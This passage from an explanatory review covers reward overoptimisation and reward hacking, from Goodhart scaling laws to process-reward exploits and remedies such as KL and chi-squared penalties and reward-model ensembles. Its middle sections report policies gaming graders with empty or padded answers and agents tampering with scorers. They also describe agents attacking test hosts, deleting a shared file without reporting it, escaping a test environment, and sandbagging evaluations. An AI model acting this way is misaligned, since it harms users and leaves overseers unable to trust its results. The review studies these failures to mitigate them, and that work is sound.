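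More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the proxies, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The larger policy gained less because it was better to begin with. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

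They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, since the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They judged their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart and cautioned that the formulas may fail for policies that can manipulate the proxy. That caution matters more now. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list rewriting the tests among the typical exploits of coding agents.

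The formula also predicts that retraining the proxy increases the gain. If a developer trains k proxies in turn on fresh comparisons, and each guides an equal share of the total distance d, the gain rises by β·d·ln k, provided α and β stay the same. With β at 0.25, d at 4 and four proxies, the increase is about 1.4. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it.

### What more comparisons buy

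Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for the largest gain in true reward that any policy can achieve:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit, so once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further can't raise the limit.

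The proof assumes each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward. The starting policy does not depend on these rewards, so its answers are average. Raising the average reward by m standard deviations requires a divergence from the starting policy of at least m²/2, so a divergence of at most K allows a gain of at most σ·√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward.

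The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. At best, a policy could find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers it has data on. The largest of n normal values averages at most √(2·ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The same quantity inflated the estimate for the streaming service's chosen show, but here it is a real gain.

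Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They rank a group of about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant answer. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large budgets the policy's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The result holds even when the comparisons contain random errors.

Additional comparisons therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. Leaving p and the constants aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.83 to 3.55, or by about 25%. The next hundredfold increase, to 30 million, adds 17%. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Each hundredfold increase also raises the justified divergence budget by only ln 100, or about 4.6.

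To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. It judged 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 questions, 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among N answers to each of 128 new questions, with N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

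With the smallest proxy, which had 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The √(ln M) and ln M fits were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and ln M fitted slightly better when the labels contained random errors. For larger proxies trained on error-free labels, √(ln M) fitted better. All the curves include a fitted constant, so the 25% above is a theoretical figure, not a measurement.

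The law limits the peak but doesn't explain the fall after it. In the theoretical model, the ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Any policy's average score then equals its average true reward, so optimising too hard is useless but never harmful. If the true reward falls, the proxy can't be this ideal estimate. It might, for example, give some unfamiliar answers very high scores when the data justify only average ones.

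### When very large errors are common

Whether harder optimisation helps depends partly on how quickly the surrogate's errors become less likely as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of share returns, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential function. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One can build such a policy by choosing a large number t and raising the total probability of answers with errors above t to 1/t. These answers then add at least 1 to the average proxy reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and for normally distributed errors with a standard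 deviation of 1.

| Error above | Share of answers | Divergence, heavy-tailed errors | Divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 500 |

When the surrogate's errors have heavy tails, a policy can exploit rarer and more extreme errors with less divergence from the original policy, so a KL penalty barely discourages it. If the policy exploits such an error in one answer in 1,000, the other 999 stay much as they were, and the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward does not improve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse outcome for a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If both have power-law tails and the error's tail is thicker, a higher score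 goes with a lower true value among the highest-scoring options.

Light-tailed errors are much safer if they are also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty then raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. The scores from two public reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. If errors were also independent, policies trained on such models should never get worse, but the gold scores in the experiments by Gao and colleagues fell.

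The likeliest explanation, in their view, is that errors depend on the true reward. Suppose true reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on ordinary answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly every answer that scores above 10 is then an ordinary one with a large error. However high the developer sets the bar, the average true reward of the selected answers stays at 1 or below. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because a slightly better answer needs a slightly smaller error.)

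Capping the proxy reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but causes problems when the outcome itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. If its reward is capped in both directions, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

### When the policy runs out of room

The true reward can fall even when the surrogate contains no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. All possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction through it.

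Suppose a chatbot's answers have room for 12 lines. A useful point takes two lines and a compliment takes one. The reward model gives a proxy reward of 1 for each, but only the useful points have true value. While there is room, the most direct way to raise the proxy reward is to add useful points and compliments in equal numbers. The answer is full when it contains four of each, which gives a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of 4.

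Now the answer is full, and the only way to raise the score is to replace a useful point with two compliments. Each replacement adds 1 to the proxy reward and subtracts 1 from the true reward. The policy ends with 12 compliments and a true reward of 0. If a compliment were worth more than half a useful point in true reward, the same replacements would raise the true reward. The true reward is therefore less likely to fall when the angle between the two reward directions is small. It is more likely to fall as training goes on, because each new limit the policy reaches turns it further from its initial direction.

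The researchers tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, because designers don't pick rewards at random. The fall was less severe for agents that gave little weight to later rewards, which suggests that long horizons make the problem worse.

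Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry. Training should stop when

(increase in proxy return) / (change in behaviour) < sin(θ)·‖R‖

where θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward's direction. In the chatbot example, θ is 45° and ‖R‖ is √2, so the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is 1.41 while the answer has room and 0.45 once it is full, so the rule stops training with four useful points in the answer.

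The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall. A developer also has to know θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the value used is too small.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The scaling experiments don't show that it can be located in advance, because Gao and colleagues could see the peak only by having the gold score at every stage. Maier, Maier and David also consider serious failure the likely default under strong optimisation. That claim is less secure, because it rests on the judgement that real errors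 are unlikely to meet the conditions for a good result, and the paper doesn't measure those errors.

### Is any surrogate safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

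where J is the expected return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because leaving one room out of the proxy can't reverse a true difference of at least one room.

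That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has proxy and true returns of 0.5. Always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are available, a proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising it never lowers the true reward, only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A policy in the interior of the set of possible policies can change slightly in any direction, and unless the two rewards point the same way, some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist for a finite set of policies, but a neural network that outputs probabilities isn't limited to a finite set.

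The definition is very strict because it counts any harmful improvement that exists, even one that training may never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and optimising it counts as hacking only if the true reward falls below the starting policy's. Suppose the chatbot began with one useful point and one compliment per answer. An answer with two useful points and eight compliments is past the peak but still better than the original. The policy has hacked its reward in this sense only when the last useful point disappears.

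### When the true reward is also a model

In both scaling experiments, the "true reward" is another reward model's score. That model is trained on judgements of answers, so its score is also a surrogate for what happens after someone uses an answer. Gao and colleagues note that a mismatch between the labels and what people want is a second source of overoptimisation, which their experiments can't capture. They add that reward models' errors may be correlated, in which case the gold model would share some of the proxy's mistakes and its scores wouldn't reveal them.

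Suppose an answer's gold score is its later benefit plus an error that all raters share, such as a liking for confident answers, and its proxy score is the gold score plus a second error. The benefit and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. If a developer picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of 100, that answer will on average be 4.3 above the mean on the proxy score, 2.9 on the gold score and 1.4 in later benefit.

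With unlimited comparisons, the proxy would match the gold model exactly. The chosen answer would then be 3.5 above the mean on both scores but only 1.8 above the mean in later benefit. Comparing only the two scores would show no error, although about half of the gain in score is not matched by later benefit.

The gap can be wider when the policy influences the raters. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shopping test, customers' immediate satisfaction rose throughout training while their true utility fell. A gold model that reproduced those immediate ratings would have shown steady improvement.

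A gold model also removes the delay, because it can judge 300,000 pairs of answers as soon as they exist. It judges both answers to the same question, whereas a service that waits 60 days to learn whether a customer has stayed observes the result of only the offer it made.

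## How do policies exploit learned rewards in practice?

When a proxy score rises and the true score doesn't, we know something has gone wrong but not what the policy is doing. In several recent experiments, researchers also read the outputs and could usually trace the exploit to a specific feature of how the surrogate computes its score. Meta's researchers did the same with their chatbot's misplaced goodbyes.

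### Finding no errors in an empty answer

A process reward model seems harder to fool than a model that scores only the finished answer, because it scores every step. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two public families of process reward models for mathematics. Skywork's models estimate the chance of success after each step, and the last estimate is the score for the whole solution. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so the solution's score is its lowest step score.

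The researchers began by altering existing solutions and recording the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Add redundant words | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |

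Reassuringly, style has little effect on either model's scores. But a false assumption also barely changes the score from Skywork's model, and Qwen's model gives almost the same score when there is no question to answer.

Next they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 4%, or about one problem in 30. With Qwen's model, the score reached 1 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. (The paper's summary puts the rewards above 0.9, which fits only the Qwen run.)

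The policy exploited Skywork's reward model by writing elaborate but wrong solutions. It exploited Qwen's by answering every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". That sentence contains no mistake, so a model that penalizes mistakes would not penalize it.

To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's answers to problems from the 2025 exam. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 and the trained one 0.641, but rewording cut the trained policy's score to 0.472. Wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions had changed the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. The policy probably learned phrasings that strongly affect the reward model's score but are rare in ordinary solutions, so a test on ordinary solutions would miss them. The other 57% of the gain remained after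 rewording, but it can't reflect much better mathematics, because accuracy hardly changed.

The policy in these runs solved almost none of the exam problems before training, so it produced very little correct work for any reward to reinforce. A stronger policy might have learned something useful from the same reward models. Even so, a score of 0.8 for wrong solutions is a failure of the reward model, regardless of how strong the policy is.

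### Adding up the step scores

A designer who trains on step scores also has to combine them, and reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. For example, a process reward model might give 0.9 to any step without a mistake and 0.2 to a step with one.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in four steps | four of 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Same solution with a wrong last step | three of 0.9, one of 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
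| Wrong solution plus five restatements of the question | eight of 0.9, one of 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Five restatements of the question and nothing else | five of 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum, padding a wrong solution earns twice as much as solving the problem. Taking the minimum instead removes the incentive to pad, because an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. But as the last row shows, a policy that never attempts the problem still does as well under the minimum as one that solves it.

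Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum to assign credit. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. To do this without rewriting the training code, they multiply each step's score r_i by a weight

w_i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

where the sum runs over the steps and T is 0.1. In the table's second row, the wrong step gets a weight of 0.997, and the weighted scores add up to 0.20, the same as the minimum.

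Researchers trained a process reward model on human labels of individual reasoning steps, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the policy was trained to maximize the sum of the step scores, training collapsed after 25 training steps. The reward model scored remarks about how to approach a problem higher than flawed attempts to solve it, so the policy learned to describe an approach without attempting a solution. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

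With the minimum, the best version averaged 48.3%, the same as a policy trained on correct answers. (The paper gives 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%.) This run later failed too, at about step 270, when the policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, much as the last row of the table would suggest. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't distinguish a harmless opening from a complete answer.

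Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. They report results for the best checkpoint from training. A developer without an answer key would have trouble identifying that checkpoint, because the reward kept rising as the policy got worse.

Supplying correct answers doesn't prevent every exploit either. In another run, the researchers doubled the weight on the process rewards and supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems. At step 361, a few long, highly repetitive responses passed the answer checker, which compared only the final answer with the key. Training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving such responses no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that their measure of repetition didn't detect.

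### Changing the number of steps

Some process reward models write out an assessment of each step before giving a verdict. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained policies with these models and tried several formulas for the reward. Most of the formulas created a different loophole.

The simplest reward is the final verdict, 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". At first, the researchers did not restrict the answer format, and the policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem it could already solve, along with the solution. The reward model scored the appended solution and gave it a reward of 1. With the step-by-step reward models, the reward reached 1 within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

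Another formula mixes the verdict y with the share of steps that the model marks as correct:

r = 0.4·(k/n) + 0.6·y

where k of the n steps are correct. If a solution has one wrong step and a verdict of 0, it earns 0.379 with 19 steps and 0.390 with 39. That looks too small to matter, but the policy was training with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When every attempt at a problem gets the same verdict, the share of correct steps is the only difference left, and the division magnifies it. The policy did start splitting simple arithmetic into many steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later on.

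A formula from earlier work pushed the policy the other way. Each correct step earns 1/n, so a fully correct solution earns 1 in total whatever its length. But the method then subtracts the average step reward b from every step, so the credit for the whole solution, leaving aside scaling, is

1 − n·b

If b is 0.1 and is subtracted at each step, a solution with a total reward of 1 gets 0 if it has ten steps and 0.9 if it has one. The policy therefore learned to put its whole solution into one step. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average from each step, and avoided it by subtracting a baseline from each token instead.

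The plain verdict worked well when the rules allowed one final answer and nothing after it. Rahman and colleagues' best policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on correct answers. So a learned reward can remain useful throughout a training run of ordinary length, at least when someone has found and closed the obvious loopholes.

In one study, rewarding a policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 attempts worked about as well as rewarding correct answers for 150 steps. Performance then collapsed once the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A previously proposed reward for confidence failed at a similar point, when the policy became confident in wrong answers.

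### Rewarding the look of a good answer

In the experiments with learned reward models, researchers have to infer which features the model likes. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, avoided this by writing the proxy themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with the reward

r = 1.0·citations + 0.7·legal terms + 0.3·length

The formula measures each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, up to a limit of 3, and does not account for whether the answer is right.

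| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses that gave a yes or no | 90% | 11% |
| Correct responses | 50% | 7% |

During training the proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed close to zero. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards about 7% were right and 4% wrong, for an average of 0.03. The policy had nearly stopped answering, but its average true reward fell only slightly because giving no answer scored no worse than guessing.

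Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, but their experiment can't establish that. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and had to end with the answer. The proxy reward kept rising with length past that limit, so the policy used all the tokens and the answer may have been cut off. They acknowledge this and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. The study also used one training run and a formula that few developers would choose. It does show clearly how a reward for one feature can displace another that the designer took for granted.

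A separate score, designed to detect responses that look expert without being correct, depended mostly on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished one response from another. A check on the form of citations also failed to detect the problem. It passed all 12 case names it found in the trained model's responses, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times and looks like a memorised string.

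A quirk rewarded in one training run can also carry over to later models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI described in April 2026. Some of OpenAI's models had learned in training to mention creatures such as goblins. OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and the feedback loop left several models mentioning creatures excessively.

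### Exploiting a learned simulator

A policy trained inside a simulator can exploit the ways it differs from the real world. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the best-known early example in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict what happens next in a video game where the player dodges fireballs, then trained a policy entirely inside that network. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

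The policy found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and it could make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. How badly the policy did there depended on the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
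| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy got a nearly perfect score in the simulator but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. A nearly deterministic simulator makes the same mistake every time, so a policy can learn to exploit that mistake. More randomness makes this strategy unreliable, although too much makes the game hard to learn. The policy could also see the simulator's internal state, which probably made its weaknesses easier to find.

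A language model that simulates an environment has an additional weakness, because the policy writes part of the model's input. For example, if the policy runs a faulty command in a simulated terminal and adds a comment saying that the command fixes the bug, the simulator might report that the tests pass. Liang and colleagues kept the chatbot's words out of their world model's prompt, but that isn't possible when the simulator has to respond to the policy's own text.

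### How often frontier models cheat

The policies in the mathematics and legal experiments were small, and they exploited the score they were trained on. Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what the policy takes advantage of: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, biases of the judge, or the environment in which the test takes place. Frontier models can reach that environment because they now work as agents with access to files, tools and sometimes the program that grades them.

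By mid-2025, the independent evaluator METR had seen models from several developers exploit bugs in scoring code or subvert the set-up of a task to get impossibly high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). When asked, the same models showed that they knew users didn't want this.

Instructions against reward hacking helped little. MIRI gives figures for one task in which a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was also 80% when the model was asked not to cheat, 70% when it was asked not to reward hack, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

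Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, whose rules specify which systems a model may attack. Another language model read the record of each attempt and flagged any action outside those rules. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, common tactics included searching the internet for solutions and attacking the system that hosted the test.

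The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines scores from the tracker's page with four that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported from it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
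| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

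The spread suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, as AISI also concluded, and doesn't simply increase with capability. But a low rate on these 25 scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Earlier in 2026, METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated, as the news site Forkast reported. In July, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem since then, or the tests may measure different things.

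### Working out what the grader wants

A policy can learn any of the exploits in the mathematics experiments without knowing that a grader exists. If a policy happens to write an empty answer and gets a high score, training makes empty answers more common. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, works out what a grader is likely to reward and acts on that, so it could exploit a flaw without first being trained on it.

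OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, beyond the situation described in the prompt. It measures this by having another language model read the reasoning that the tested model writes before answering. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. OpenAI's Astra model solves more tasks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol with far less written reasoning, so it might reason about its graders just as often but mention them less. The same doubt applies to tests for cheating, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

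InternetUA reports that a study Anthropic published in August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. That would make an exploitable reward harmful even if the developer never deploys the model on the task where it learned to cheat.

A model can reason about its grader and still misunderstand it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Forkast reports that in about 70% of the cases where the model tried to game this evaluation, it was completely wrong about what was being measured and so chose strategies that didn't work.

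## Which remedies reduce exploitation, and what do they cost?

The most direct remedy is to correct the faulty reward. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour. It also warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. A small correction can help for a while, as it did when Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum. But developers can correct only the faults they have found, so other remedies are meant to limit the harm from those they haven't.

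### Keeping the policy close to where it started

A KL penalty, like early stopping, limits how far a policy moves, but it holds back good changes along with bad ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a small chatbot with a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to keep the true reward from falling, and that a penalty this strong significantly lowered the policy's final performance. Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule gives up part of the true reward, and Aouad and colleagues' limit on useful divergence depends on how many comparisons the developer has.

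The standard KL penalty compares the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give to each action. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argue for comparing how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. In one of their tests, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has almost the same action probabilities as the starting policy, but it leaves patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range, in states that the starting policy rarely visited.

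Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s,a)·[μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a) − 1]

Here μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the new and starting policies spend on each combination, with later visits given less weight. This quantity equals the coverage coefficient minus 1, so it discourages rare behaviour more strongly than the KL divergence does. Pessimistic selection also penalises the coverage coefficient.

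The chi-squared divergence also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the starting policy's behaviour, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations over that behaviour. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

This is because the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ² times that standard deviation. Any proxy gain beyond that maximum must come from an increase in the true reward.

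Suppose r is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4. If χ² is 9, the true reward may have fallen by up to about 0.4. To use the formula, a developer needs some measurements of the true reward to estimate r.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. For each penalty, it uses the strength that gave the best result.

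| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

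Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than it started. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear. With the chi-squared penalty, every policy improved. In glucose control, the improvement was 86% of that from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it was only 11%, perhaps because good policies there are very different from the starting one.

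Comparing visited states rather than actions seems to matter more than choosing chi-squared over KL. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on visited states scored best, at −10.24. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing visited states is equivalent to comparing actions, and the scores of 16.94 and 16.81 differ by less than the spread among the KL runs.

Laidlaw and colleagues need a second network because there is no direct formula for how often a policy visits each state. They train this network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and keep retraining it as the policy changes. They also used the true reward to find the best strength for each penalty, which a developer waiting months for outcomes couldn't do.

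They expect the choice of penalty to matter more for language-model agents that use tools over many turns. The penalty may also be harder to apply to these agents, because small changes at each step multiply into a very large χ² if an agent's state includes its whole history, as in the earlier two-button example.

### Asking several reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows the result of each method for three invented answers.

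| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Overrated by one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Overrated by all five | 7 from all five | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A policy trained on the mean of the five models' scores would still learn to give the answer that one model overrates instead of the sound one. Using the minimum score or penalizing variance among the scores prevents this, but neither helps when all five models make the same mistake.

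The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With either the minimum or the variance penalty, the true reward never fell when they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. In the runs with reversed labels, the final true reward was about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model.

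In PPO training, the same two methods reduced the fall in true reward but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the fall with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large to do the same.

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute as a single model, both to train and to score each answer. The extra compute was small for Coste and colleagues, whose main reward models had 44 million parameters and whose policy had 1.4 billion. It is much larger when each reward model is as large as the policy.

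*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking overall but did not reduce some kinds, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they still didn't eliminate reward hacking, and pretraining several models is much more expensive.

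*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why enlarging an ensemble does not remove a bias its members share. As the ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, which includes that bias. Suppose each member's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five members lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more members cannot lower it below 1.

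Shared errors are especially likely when people judge answers before the outcome. If raters believe a chatbot's confident forecast that there will be no more frost, all five reward models will learn to favour the forecast. Neither Coste and colleagues' experiments nor Gao and colleagues' could reveal this kind of error.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from one trained reward model, which would take less computation than using an ensemble. Such an estimate can still identify answers on which the reward model has little data, but it offers no obvious way to detect a mistake that the raters made consistently.

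### Fresh labels and the 60-day problem

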